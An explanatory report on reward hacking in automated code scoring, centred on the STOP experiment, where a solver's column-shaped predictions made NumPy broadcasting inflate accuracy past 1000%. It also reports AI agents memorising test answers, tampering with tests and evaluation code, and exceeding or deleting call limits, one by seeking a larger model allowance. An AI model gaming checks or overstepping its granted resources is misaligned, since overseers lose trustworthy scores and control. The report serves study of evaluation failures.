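# Reward hacking through output shape in automated code evaluation

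## How programs are scored by other programs

Automated code evaluation means running a program and having a second program measure how well it did. Universities use it to mark programming homework, and software companies use it to test each change to their code. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it far more important because they write code faster than people can read it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI agents produce more code than any developer can review, automated tests are the only oversight left.

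The program under test is the *candidate*, now usually written by a language model. The program that runs the candidate and returns a number is the *scoring function*. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "utility function"; *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, uses "grader"; and *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, uses "verifier". These terms are interchangeable here.

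### From a program to a number

Suppose a program must label 20 emails, with 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. The reference is a list of the correct labels, twelve 1s and eight 0s, written by a person who read the emails.

The scoring function first runs the candidate on the 20 emails, usually in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty code can do little damage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for competitive programming problems, in which programs run in a sandbox with a time limit and get no credit if they fail to compile, crash or run too long.

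Next, the scoring function collects the output. Whoever writes the function has to decide in advance where the answer will be and what it will look like. For maths questions, the Reflection Team told its model to put the final answer inside a particular formatting command, and the scoring function took whatever was inside it. For web search questions, the scoring function looked for the words "The answer is:" and gave zero if it couldn't extract anything. In the email example, it takes what the candidate returns and treats it as a list of 20 labels.

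The scoring program then compares each label with the reference label in the same position. This is easy when the labels are 0s and 1s, but with other kinds of answer the program can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. The Reflection Team started from an existing library for checking mathematical answers and found that it rejected some correct ones because of their notation, such as a square root typed as "sqrt(13)". The library also tended to accept wrong answers because it sometimes converted an expression into the wrong kind of mathematical object before comparing it.

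The last piece of arithmetic is to add up the matches and divide by the number of items. If 17 of the 20 labels agree with the reference, then

score = matches / items = 17 / 20 = 0.85,

or an accuracy of 85%. A reader will take for granted that such a score lies between 0 and 1. It does, as long as the count of matches cannot exceed the count of items, but nothing in the division enforces that. Some scoring functions avoid fractions altogether. The one for Reflection's competitive programming problems returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, whereas Anthropic advises partial credit for tasks with several components.

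A scoring function is most useful for choosing among many candidate programs. A very simple example is the starting program of Zelikman and colleagues, which prompts a language model for several improved versions of a piece of code, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. If three spam filters score 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, it returns the one that scored 0.90, regardless of how each filter got its score.

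### The goal and the score

The designers want a filter that will sort tomorrow's mail, and this is the *intended goal*. Labeling those 20 emails has no use in itself, because the person who wrote down the answers has already done it. The score measures only how well a program agrees with a reference on this small sample of old mail. Scoring works because programs that do well on the sample often do well on new mail too. The Qwen Team makes the strong general claim that every verifier anyone can build is a proxy for what people want, "never the intent itself".

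There is some evidence that code can pass its tests and still fall short of what a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, want. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that gives AI agents real issues from popular Python projects and grades each repair by running the project's tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed maintainers repairs that had passed this grading, and they would have rejected many of them. Some newer benchmarks try to measure more of what maintainers want. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark of the same name that combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers, which covers such things as build problems and the project's own conventions.

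A scoring function is *misspecified* if it gives high scores to some output that fails the intended goal. By this definition, nearly all scoring functions are misspecified. For example, a program with the 20 answers copied into it scores 100% on the emails without doing any filtering. So the useful question is usually how bad the misspecification is and how likely it is that some candidate will benefit from it.

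*Reward hacking* is the selection of unintended behaviour because a misspecified score rewards it. This follows Zelikman and colleagues' informal definition. A formal definition also exists, in which increasing a proxy reward pulls a system away from the true objective. The informal definition does not require intent. A language model may accidentally write a bug that raises a program's score, and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring program will then keep the bug.

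The Qwen Team uses "reward hacking" more narrowly, for cases in which an AI agent actively exploits a shortcut, such as looking up the published solution. It treats wrong solutions that pass weak tests as ordinary false positives. This distinction is useful to people who monitor agents' conduct, but less useful for bugs in an answer's form, where the only evidence may be an unusual number and a program that looks reasonable. This report uses the broader sense.

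### Lists, columns and shapes

Programs that handle many numbers usually store them in *arrays*. An array is a block of values laid out along one or more dimensions, and its *shape* is the size of each dimension. The 20 spam labels can sit in a flat list:

[1, 0, 1, 1, ...]

This array has one dimension of length 20, and programmers write its shape as (20,). The same labels can also sit in a column, with 20 rows and one number in each:

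[[1], [0], [1], [1], ...]

Now there are two dimensions, 20 rows by 1 column, and the shape is (20, 1). Columns are common because a program that predicts several things about each email, such as whether it is spam and whether it is urgent, would naturally return a table with one row per email and one column per prediction. If the program makes only one prediction per email, the same table has a single column.

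A person checking the labels by hand would ignore the extra brackets and count 17 matches out of 20 either way, but software may not. The comparison step above assumed that the candidate's labels and the reference labels were flat lists that pair off one to one. When the scoring function receives a column instead, it can stop with an error message, and somebody quickly fixes the problem. It can also carry on and return a number that measures something other than the share of correct labels.

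The second outcome is a *silent error*, a fault that yields a wrong value without stopping the program. It can happen even without arrays. Suppose a candidate spam filter labels every email correctly but returns the labels as text, "1" and "0", while the reference holds the numbers 1 and 0. Python treats text and numbers as unequal and raises no error, so the filter gets zero matches and scores 0%.

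Even in serious work, grading errors can lower scores without being noticed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Several things changed at once, so the whole increase can't be attributed to rounding. The faults had been hard to notice because the original score looked like an ordinary mediocre result.

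An output with the wrong shape can also raise a score. In the Self-Taught Optimizer experiments of 2023, a candidate program produced predictions in an unintended shape, and the scoring function returned an accuracy of over 1000%.

### Three ways to score well without solving the task

A candidate can get a high score by returning output in a form that the scoring function interprets incorrectly. In the email example, the candidate would return a column of labels to a scoring function written for a flat list. This can happen even when the reference is correct, the emails are a fair sample, and nobody has changed the scoring code.

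A candidate can also return well-formed output that fits only the tests, like the spam filter with 20 answers copied into it. Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this. Each of its 30 tasks comes with visible tests, which check features one at a time, and hidden tests, which combine the same features as a real user would. An agent building a database sees separate tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets, and the difference between the two pass rates measures the hacking. Every model they tried could pass nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent, asked for a compiler (a program that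 translates code into a form the machine can run), produced 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers.

Finally, a candidate can alter the scorer itself, for example by overwriting the reference labels or changing the code that counts the matches. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of how one of its models behaved on software repair tasks during training. The review flagged tampering with the tests in 3.7% of attempts, tampering with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.3%, and overfitting to visible tests in 30%. These behaviours don't seem to have helped, since attempts with them passed between 41% and 52% of the time, against 60% for the model overall. The team had already blocked some of the easier shortcuts in these environments, and a model may also resort to such behaviours mainly on tasks that are going badly.

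This report is about misread output. People often discuss it together with memorisation and tampering, but the standard remedies for those two problems do little about it. Hidden tests expose the memorising spam filter, because it has no answers for emails it has not seen, but they do not expose the filter that returns a column of labels, because the scoring function misreads the column on new emails too. Running the candidate in a sandbox, away from the reference and the scoring code, guards against tampering, but a candidate can still return a column through the normal output channel.

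### What the scores decide

In 2026, coding scores are used to rank models, so a faulty score can affect decisions far removed from the script that produced it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that AI companies promote new models with these scores and that other companies use them to choose tools. He thinks many of the leaderboards do not deserve this trust, and his best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026. Rankings also average scores that are already averages. The index on Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives equal weight to three benchmarks, and each benchmark score is a mean over three attempts at every task, so an impossible score on a single task would be hard to spot in the final figure.

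Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a high reward more likely. The reward is often the output of a scoring function. The Reflection Team trained its Beam model on more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, across programming and other work. For command-line tasks, a reference solution had to earn exactly 1.0 five times out of five, and a script that did nothing had to earn 0.0 just as reliably. A scoring function that misreads columns could pass both checks, because neither script has to return a column. The team also had an adversarial agent try to earn full reward with wrong solutions, and discarded every task on which it succeeded.

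In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed leading models to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without solving them, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). They conclude that such weaknesses corrupt both rankings and training. Their count includes shortcuts of every kind, so it doesn't give a separate rate for misread output.

The remaining use is automated program search, where the score controls the output most directly. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists the usual parts as a scoring function, a stock of candidate programs, one or more language models that write variations on them, and a procedure that picks which programs to build on next. Google began selling a system of this type, AlphaEvolve, to all its cloud customers in July 2026. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available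 to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), reports that the payments company Klarna used it to speed up the training of a model, and that the search went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. The customer supplies a starting program and a script that scores the variations. AlphaEvolve then searches for programs that maximise the number the script returns, and the customer is responsible for getting the script right.

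## The Self-Taught Optimizer and its accuracy of over 1000%

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is an earlier and much smaller program search than AlphaEvolve, and the people who ran it also wrote its scoring scripts. Zelikman and colleagues described it in October 2023, when three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research. An early version of the paper appeared as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on optimisation that year, and the final version came out in 2024 at COLM, a conference on language modelling.

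People often get better results from a language model by using a *scaffolding program*, which is ordinary code that calls the model several times and combines its answers. Writing a good one takes trial and error, and the team wanted to know whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could improve the scaffolding program that was calling it. Only the code changed during the experiments, not GPT-4 itself, which is why the team doesn't call the system full recursive self-improvement.

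### An improver that works on its own code

The central program is the *improver*, I. It takes a scoring function u, a program s and a language model L, and returns a new program s′:

s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) much greater than u(s).

The team wrote the first version, the *seed improver*, in about twenty lines of Python. It builds a prompt that contains the current program and the source code of the scoring function. The prompt casts GPT-4 as an expert in optimising algorithms and asks for an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial". The seed improver requests several answers at once, with the model's randomness setting fairly high so that the answers differ, and extracts the code from each. The choice among them takes one line:

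`best_solution = max(new_solutions, key=utility)`

This line doesn't check whether the highest score is plausible. It also leaves the original program out of the comparison, so the seed improver can return a program worse than the one it started with.

The team showed GPT-4 the scoring code because the alternatives had worked less well. When they described the scoring function only in English, GPT-4 made fewer non-trivial improvements. They also tried writing the limits on running time and number of calls into the seed improver's own prompt, but GPT-4 dropped those instructions when it revised the improver. So they gave each improver the scoring function both as a function it could call and as a text, the *utility description*, with the essential parts of the source code.

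An improver is itself a program, so one improver can work on another, or on its own code. That requires a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues define the *meta-utility* û as the average score that an improver achieves on a collection D of ordinary tasks, each made up of a scoring function u and a starting program s:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over all tasks (u, s) in D.

Here |D| is the number of tasks. To compute û, STOP runs the improver once on each task, scores the resulting programs and takes the mean. In the main experiment, D held five identical copies of one task because GPT-4's answers vary from run to run, so a single run would be a noisy measure. If the five resulting programs scored 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70, the improver's meta-utility would be 0.62.

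Each round of self-improvement then applies the current improver to its own source code, with the meta-utility as the scoring function:

I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L).

The seed improver, I_0, produces I_1, which produces I_2, and so on for a number of rounds that the team set in advance.

The search has two levels. At the lower level, an improver asks GPT-4 for better programs for the task. At the upper level, an improver asks GPT-4 for better improvers, and scoring each of those requires running the lower level again. According to the published description of the meta-utility, an improver can call it at most 37 times, and each call runs up to five tests with up to six requests to GPT-4 per test. In practice, a single round took about 3,000 requests to GPT-4. Hardly anyone would read all the resulting programs, so the scores in effect determined which ones were kept.

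GPT-4 proposed several search strategies for the improver. The most common was beam search, which keeps a list of the best attempts so far and tries to extend each one. It also proposed genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate earlier programs, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end. All these strategies use the scoring function to compare programs, so a more elaborate improver is no safer against a wrong score than the seed improver.

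### Learning parity with noise

The task in the main experiment was *learning parity with noise*. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits, and the string's label depends only on the bits in those positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1s, and 0 if the number is even. For instance, if the secret positions are 2, 5 and 9, the string 0100100011 has a 1 in all three, so its label is 1.

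A program for this task, here called a *solver*, receives a set of strings with their labels and must predict the correct labels of new strings. A few of the given labels are wrong, and these errors are called noise. Without noise, the puzzle is easy to solve with Gaussian elimination, a standard method for systems of equations. Researchers conjecture that no practical method exists for very long strings when there is noise.

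Zelikman and colleagues used strings of 10 bits, so there are only 1,024 possible sets of positions and a solver could try them all. Each position had a 30% chance of being in the secret set. The solver received 100 labelled training strings and had to label 20 test strings, with a time limit of two seconds. The team chose the task because it is hard, quick to score, and less well known than puzzles whose solutions are widely available online.

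A solver's score is its accuracy on the 20 test strings, averaged over 20 puzzles with different secret positions. The team also measured an improver on 50 new puzzles to check that its results on the first 20 were not just luck. A solver that guesses at random scores about 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

### Scores in ordinary runs

With GPT-4, the seed improver produced solvers that scored about 61% on average. Asking GPT-4 for one improved solver, without scoring any alternatives, gave 57.7% when attempts that ended in an error were excluded and 49.6% when they were included. A greedy method reached 64.2%. It makes as many requests as it can, keeps the best solver, and repeats from there until the budget runs out.

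Self-improvement raised the average further over the first one to three rounds, across five runs. It did not work with weaker models. Only 12% of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%, and the average fell. The average also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more slowly, in part because most of its changes were small and harmless. The seed improver started out higher with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, at 65%. The team attributes this mainly to GPT-4 more often writing complicated solvers that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data.

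The team then tested one of the better improvers, produced by four rounds on noisy parity, on five other tasks without further training. It beat the seed improver on all five. On parity without noise, the starting solver scored 50.0%, the seed improver's solvers 59.3% and the improved improver's solvers 81.7%. On a quadratic assignment problem, where the goal is to find the best placement of facilities in a set of locations, the corresponding scores were 20.4%, 20.6% and 22.1%.

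These are the sizes of effect that the experiments were meant to detect: a few percentage points in some cases, some twenty in others.

### The score

The team's original scoring function for noisy parity calculated accuracy in one line:

`acc = np.sum(y_hat == y) / n_test`

`np` is NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays. `y_hat` holds the solver's predictions, `y` the correct labels and `n_test` the number of test strings. The double equals sign gives true wherever the two arrays match, and `np.sum` counts the trues. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the spam example. The code is correct for two flat lists of 20 labels, and many programmers would write it this way.

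One candidate returned its predictions as "an array with dimensions that were not as intended". NumPy raised no error, and the scoring function returned an "accuracy" of over 1000%.

An accuracy of over 1000% is more than 10 when written as a fraction. If the test set had 20 strings, as in the published settings, the scoring function must have counted more than 200 matches among 20 predictions. Broadcasting, NumPy's rule for combining arrays of different shapes, can produce such a count.

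Zelikman and colleagues write that the code may "improve" the seed improver so that it returns predictions in a different shape. This is hard to take literally, because an improver returns a program's source code, while the solver returns predictions. The most natural reading is that GPT-4 wrote a solver with oddly shaped output while an improver was searching for better solvers. It is unclear from the wording whether that improver was the seed or one of its successors.

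STOP's design allowed a score of 10. In the 2023 version, the definition of a scoring function allows any real number, and one of the five extra tasks had results well above 1. This task was maximum cut, which asks for a division of a network into two groups with as many connections between them as possible. The paper lists 587.2 for the seed improver and 742.7 for the improved one. The 2024 version gives the same results as 58.7% and 74.2%. Its definition says that the values are bounded, and its mathematical appendix assumes scores between 0 and 1.

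That appendix proves that, given enough independent tasks, an improver's average score on them will probably be close to its expected score on new tasks from the same source. This is a guarantee against overfitting to the tasks in D. A score of 10 violates the theorem's assumption about the range of scores. Even if every score were within that range, the theorem would still hold for a function that counted the wrong thing on every task, because it takes the scoring functions as given.

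Zelikman and colleagues classify the episode as reward hacking, which by their definition requires the selection of an unintended behaviour. They report the faulty score but don't say whether the search kept the program that earned it. The seed improver would have kept it unless another candidate in the same batch scored higher or someone stopped the run. So the classification is reasonable, but readers have to infer the selection from the code.

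The STOP paper recommends defining scoring functions carefully and suggests that later work use STOP to test general techniques for countering reward hacking. The published scoring code contains a much simpler fix.

### The repair

In the utility description for noisy parity, two extra steps come before the comparison. One of them is

`predictions = np.array(predictions).reshape(-1)`

and the other does the same to the correct labels. `np.array` turns whatever the solver returned into a NumPy array, and `reshape(-1)` flattens the array into a single list. A column of 20 rows becomes a flat list of 20 numbers, the two sides pair off one to one, and the count of matches can't go above 20. Whether flattening is the best response to a wrongly shaped answer is a separate matter, but it does remove this particular way of scoring over 100%.

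The team did not make this change everywhere. The utility description for parity without noise, the task on which the improved improver reached 81.7%, still compares the raw predictions with the correct labels and divides by 20. This is the original line with longer variable names. The task's starting solver returns a flat list of coin flips, which is scored correctly, but if GPT-4 rewrote the solver to return a column, the comparison would go wrong as before. The description is the same in the 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper.

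Some of the other descriptions check the form of an answer. For maximum cut, the scoring function returns 0 unless the answer has exactly one entry for each point in the network and divides the points into exactly two groups. For quadratic assignment, it gives no credit unless the answer uses every location. The team evidently knew how to write such checks. They probably left one out here because a list of 0s and 1s hardly seems to need checking, whereas an invalid cut or assignment is an obvious way to cheat.

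The noiseless experiment may not have run with the fault in place. According to Appendix K of the paper, a utility description "need not match the true code exactly". For example, the team usually hid logging code and random seeds from GPT-4, and showed it a simpler way of enforcing time limits than the one they used.

The description for noisy parity has three puzzles and a limit of 100 milliseconds, while the paper's account of the experiment has 20 puzzles and a limit of two seconds. The description also begins with a comment that the function returns the number of correct predictions, but the function returns a fraction. The code that scored the noiseless solvers may therefore have flattened their output even though the description doesn't, and the real repair for noisy parity may equally have differed from the published one.

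The reported results don't settle it either. All the averages for noiseless parity are below 100%, as one would expect from a working scoring function. An inflated score among many low ones could still leave an average below 100%, but there is no sign of that here.

### What nobody has reported

Zelikman and colleagues describe the episode in a single paragraph. They don't give the shape of the faulty array or the exact score, and they don't say how many candidates returned such output or in which round of self-improvement it happened. They also don't print the solver or the rest of the original scoring function. The most likely shape is a column of 20 rows, but this is a guess based on how NumPy works and the size of the reported accuracy.

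They also don't say whether GPT-4 exploited the line knowingly. An improver's prompt for a task includes the utility description and tells the model that this function will determine its score. If the description at the time contained the original comparison, as seems likely, GPT-4 could see the faulty line when it wrote the solver. It would not have seen the line at the upper level of the search, where the prompt shows only the general form of the meta-utility and no details of the task.

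But GPT-4 could also have returned a column by accident. A solver that stores the test strings as a table of 20 rows and 10 columns, and multiplies it by a column of 10 weights, gets a column of 20 predictions. A neural network with one output usually returns a column too, and GPT-4 has written neural networks for this task. In both cases the code has to flatten the result at the end, a step that human programmers often forget. The paper quotes no plan or comment from GPT-4 that mentions the trick, so an accident seems more likely, though the evidence is thin either way.

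The team saw something similar with the limits on how often an improver could call GPT-4 or the scoring function. At first they didn't strictly enforce these limits. Most of the programs that GPT-4 wrote stayed within them, but the few that didn't performed better, so the search selected them as the better improvers. In other cases GPT-4 left the limits out when revising an improver and gave "simplification" as the reason.

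At least one proposal looks more deliberate, because in it the improver tried to create a new connection to the language model with a larger allowance than it had received. The team is still wary of reading motives into such code and calls a model's "intent" ill-defined.

Some of the missing facts may be recoverable from the code. In the 2023 version of the paper, the team promised to release it, and in the 2024 version they say it is public on GitHub. The code can show how they scored solvers in the final experiments, but reconstructing the original failure would require the scoring function from before the repair and the solver that triggered the failure.

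## How a change of array shape inflates the score

If a solver returns its predictions as a column, NumPy's broadcasting rule makes the original scoring line go wrong at its first step, where it compares the predictions with the correct labels.

### The broadcasting rule

When two arrays have the same shape, NumPy pairs off their elements one to one. When the shapes differ, it tries to stretch the arrays until they match. The library's official guide, NumPy's *Broadcasting*, sets out the conditions:

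1. NumPy lines up the two shapes from the right and compares the sizes in each position. If one array has fewer dimensions, the missing ones count as size 1.
2. Two sizes are compatible if they are equal or if one of them is 1. Any other pair raises an error.
3. Wherever one size is 1 and the other is larger, NumPy repeats the smaller array's values along that dimension until the sizes agree.

This is usually what the programmer wants. In one of the guide's examples, a colour image has the shape (256, 256, 3), with three colour values for each pixel, and the programmer wants to scale each colour by a different amount. Multiplying the image by a list of three numbers does this for all 65,536 pixels in one line.

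Now take 20 predictions in a column and 20 labels in a flat list:

```
predictions:  20 x  1
labels:            20
result:       20 x 20
```

The labels have only one dimension, so NumPy treats their shape as (1, 20). The predictions have shape (20, 1). The two shapes are compatible because in each position, one of the sizes is 1. NumPy repeats the column of predictions 20 times across and the row of labels 20 times down, and the result is a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns.

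This happens because NumPy adds the missing dimension on the left. If the dimension went on the right, the labels would become a column too, and the two columns would pair off correctly. But the standard that Data APIs publishes for Python's array libraries allows extra dimensions only on the left, so a flat list always behaves like a row.

Other libraries give the same result. *Broadcasting*, from OpenMV, a maker of small programmable cameras, describes a nearly identical case in which comparing a list of 5 with a column of 5 gives a 5 by 5 grid. A programmer who wants five comparisons has to reshape one of the arrays first. In PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, adding a column of 4 to a list of 4 once gave a column of 4 but now gives a 4 by 4 grid, according to its *Broadcasting semantics*.

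### Twenty comparisons become 400

A smaller case is easier to check by hand. Suppose three test strings have the labels 1, 0 and 0, and a solver predicts all three correctly but returns them in a column. NumPy then makes nine comparisons:

| | 1st label: 1 | 2nd label: 0 | 3rd label: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1st prediction: 1** | match | – | – |
| **2nd prediction: 0** | – | match | match |
| **3rd prediction: 0** | – | match | match |

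The programmer wanted only the three comparisons on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and all three match. The other six compare a prediction with the label of a different string. Two of those also match, because the second and third strings have the same label. Dividing the five matches by the three strings gives an accuracy of 167%.

With 20 strings, the grid has 400 cells, 20 of which are on the diagonal. According to NumPy's documentation, `np.sum` adds all the elements of an array by default. The scoring line therefore counts the matches in the whole grid and divides the total by 20.

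### The score of a column

Let n be the number of test strings, a the number of labels that are 1, and p the number of predictions that are 1. Each prediction of 1 matches every label that is 1, which gives a·p matches. Each of the n − p predictions of 0 matches every label that is 0, which gives another (n − a)(n − p). The score is therefore

score = (a·p + (n − a)(n − p)) / n.

The formula contains only counts, so shuffling the column of predictions at random would not change the score, although many of the strings would then have the wrong label.

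Take 20 test strings of which 8 have the label 1. A solver that gets everything right predicts eight 1s, so the grid contains 8 × 8 + 12 × 12 = 208 matches, and the score is 208 / 20 = 10.4. A solver that returns nothing but zeros gets 12 × 20 = 240 matches and a score of 12. These are the scores of four solvers in both forms:

| Predictions | Score as a flat list | Score as a column |
|---|---|---|
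| all correct | 100% | 1040% |
| all 0 | 60% | 1200% |
| all 1 | 40% | 800% |
| all wrong | 0% | 960% |

The column of zeros scores higher than the column of correct answers, and a solver that gets every label wrong still scores 9.6, or 960%. With these labels the formula simplifies to 12 − 0.2p, where p is the number of 1s in the column, so each additional 1 lowers the score by 0.2, whether or not it is in the right place.

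If exactly half the labels are 1s, even the number of predicted 1s doesn't affect the score. With a = 10, the grid has 10p + 10(20 − p) = 200 matches for every p, so any column of 0s and 1s scores exactly 10.

Correct predictions in a column can't score less than that. Setting p = a in the formula and rearranging gives

score = n/2 + 2(a − n/2)² / n.

The second term contains a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when half the labels are 1s. A perfect solver that returns a column of 20 predictions therefore scores at least 10, or 1000%.

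### How well a column fits the reported score

The column is a reconstruction, but it agrees closely with the figure Zelikman and colleagues reported. The agreement depends on using the published number of test strings, 20. With 100, a correct column would have scored at least 5000%.

In the main experiment, a solver's score was an average over 20 puzzles, and it's possible to estimate what a column would have averaged. In nearly all the puzzles, the labels of the test strings behave like fair coin flips. Suppose that a solver's true accuracy is q, written as a fraction. Each of the 20 comparisons on the diagonal then matches with probability q, and each of the other 380 matches about half the time, by chance. The expected number of matches is 20q + 190, and dividing by 20 gives

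average score ≈ 9.5 + q.

A perfect solver would average about 10.5, one that is right 60% of the time about 10.1, and one that guesses at random about 10. About 3% of puzzles have an empty secret set, so all their labels are 0 and a correct column scores 20, which raises a perfect solver's average to nearly 10.8. A column from almost any solver with some skill would therefore tend to average slightly over 10, or 1000%, though with only 20 puzzles a weak solver could fall a little below that by chance.

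This average still reflects the true accuracy, though the score on a single puzzle does not. When the labels contain more 1s than 0s, a good solver's predictions usually do too, and that agreement raises the score. But the other 380 comparisons contribute far more to the total and add a lot of noise.

An array of shape (k, 20), with a complete set of predictions in each row, would also fit. Its last dimension matches the 20 labels, so each row is compared with them correctly, and the score is the sum of the rows' accuracies. A score above 10 requires more than ten rows, such as eleven that are each 95% correct or seventeen that are each 60% correct. A solver might return such an array if it made several guesses at the secret set and failed to pick one.

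If the solver returned predictions for all 1,024 possible sets, the score would be about 512, or 51,200%, and "over 1000%" would be an odd way to describe that. A stack of between eleven and a few dozen rows is possible, but the column seems more likely because forgetting a single step would produce it and the resulting score would be very close to the one reported.

People also make this mistake without a language model. In *Accuracy over 100%*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user took a tutorial with an accuracy of about 0.64 and changed only the neural network and the dataset, switching to handwritten digits. The program then reported accuracies of 13.40 and 12.43. The code kept its predictions in a column, compared them with the labels, added up the matches and divided by the number of samples. Changing the code to return a flat list corrected the accuracies, though the user didn't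 know why. Someone replied that the cause was probably unwanted broadcasting.

With more than two possible labels, the number of matches can be found by multiplying the number of predictions of each label by the number of true cases of that label, then adding the results. If ten digits are about equally common, around one in ten of the unwanted comparisons matches by chance, so the score is roughly a tenth of the number of pictures compared at once. Scores of 12 and 13 would fit batches of somewhat more than 100 pictures, although the thread doesn't give the batch size.

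A warning doesn't always prevent this mistake. Another thread, *Top_p, top_class = ps.topk(1, dim=1)*, concerns a teaching notebook that compares a column of 64 predictions with a list of 64 labels. The notebook includes a warning that a plain comparison would give a 64 by 64 grid, and it reshapes the labels to prevent this. A learner thought the grid was the goal and proposed a change that would have brought it back. Another member then explained that each prediction should be compared only with its own label.

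There is little data on how common the fault is. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, reviewed 28 PyTorch problems that other researchers had collected from Stack Overflow and reproduced. Thirteen raised an error, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent bugs, one of which was an accuracy computed on broadcast shapes. Nine cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Gwardys' tool for finding silent bugs couldn't have caught the accuracy bug, because it tests the model, and the fault was in the code around the model.

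### What the original line does with other shapes

The column is one of several shapes that a solver might return by mistake. The following table gives the results of the original line for 20 labels in a flat list, eight of them 1s, on a current version of NumPy:

| Shape of the predictions | Contents | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20,) | correct predictions | 20 | 1.0 |
| (1, 20) | correct predictions in a single row | 20 | 1.0 |
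| (20, 1) | correct predictions in a column | 400 | 10.4 |
| (2, 20) | correct predictions in both rows | 40 | 2.0 |
| (20, 20) | correct predictions in every row | 400 | 20.0 |
| a single number | 0 | 20 | 0.6 |
| (19,) | correct predictions with the last one missing | none | error |

The single row has an unintended shape too, but it does no harm, because NumPy would have turned the labels into a row anyway.

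The single-column array and the 20 by 20 array both lead to 400 comparisons, but they produce different scores. In the 20 by 20 array, each column holds predictions for one string, and NumPy compares them all with that string's label. All 400 comparisons match, so the score is 20.

A single number is repeated to match the length of the labels, so a solver that returns only 0 gets 60%, as if it had predicted 0 for all 20 strings. The score looks ordinary and is close to the 61% that the seed improver's solvers averaged in the real experiment.

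Only the array with a missing prediction causes an error, although it contains 19 correct answers. The sizes 19 and 20 differ and neither is 1, so NumPy can't stretch either array to match the other. Before version 1.25, NumPy gave only a warning when a program used `==` to compare arrays of incompatible shapes.

With the two-row array, a solver can get a perfect score without predicting anything. Suppose the first row is all 0s and the second is all 1s. Each label matches exactly one of the two rows, so the line counts 20 matches and returns 1.0. Nobody could tell from that number that the solver had predicted nothing. Two rows of coin flips would also average 100%, with some variation from puzzle to puzzle.

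### The divisor that stayed the same

The numerator and denominator of an accuracy must refer to the same comparisons. In the original line, the count of matches came from the comparison's output array, while `n_test` came from the experiment's settings. When the array grew from 20 cells to 400, the number of matches grew with it, but the divisor stayed at 20. This pushed the score above 1, which is impossible for an accuracy. With a divisor of 400, the score might have been wrong but still within the valid range.

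Many programmers would have written the line differently:

`acc = np.mean(y_hat == y)`

For two flat lists of 20, this gives the same answer as the original. By default, `np.mean` averages over all the array's elements, according to NumPy's documentation, so it always divides by the number of comparisons made and the result can't exceed 1. When the correct predictions are arranged as a column and eight of the 20 labels are 1s, the result is 208 / 400 = 0.52.

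The comparison has gone wrong in the same way, but an accuracy of 52% raises no suspicion, even though it makes a perfect solver look hardly better than random guessing. The column of zeros would get 240 / 400 = 0.60, the same as its score as a flat list, and would again beat the correct column. Averaging over many puzzles wouldn't help much, because the average would be about 0.475 + q/20, which puts a perfect solver at 52.5% and a random one at 50%.

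The team was lucky, in a sense, that their line had a fixed divisor, because it gave a faulty program a score so large that no one could mistake it for an accuracy. With `np.mean`, the search would probably have discarded the solver, and the fault could have stayed in the scoring function for the rest of the experiment.

### A perfect fit to noisy data

Shape mistakes can also produce the best score legitimately possible. Amini gives an example in the blog post *Fun with numpy broadcasting* (2022), using linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. The usual score for such a fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means the line passes through every point.

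Amini generates 50 random values of x, computes 2x − 1 for each, and adds random noise to get y. With this much noise, a straight line should account for a bit more than half of the variation in y, an R² of about 0.57, but the program reports 1.0.

The values of 2x − 1 are in a column of shape (50, 1), and the noise is in a flat list of shape (50,). Adding them gives a 50 by 50 grid instead of 50 values of y. Each column of the grid contains all 50 values of 2x − 1, with the same noise value added to each. This moves the line up or down without scattering the points around it.

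The regression software treats the grid as 50 separate problems. It fits a line to each, finds an R² of 1 every time, and reports the average, which is also 1. Amini confirms this by printing the intercepts of the 50 fitted lines. Each equals one of the noise values minus 1, as expected under this explanation.

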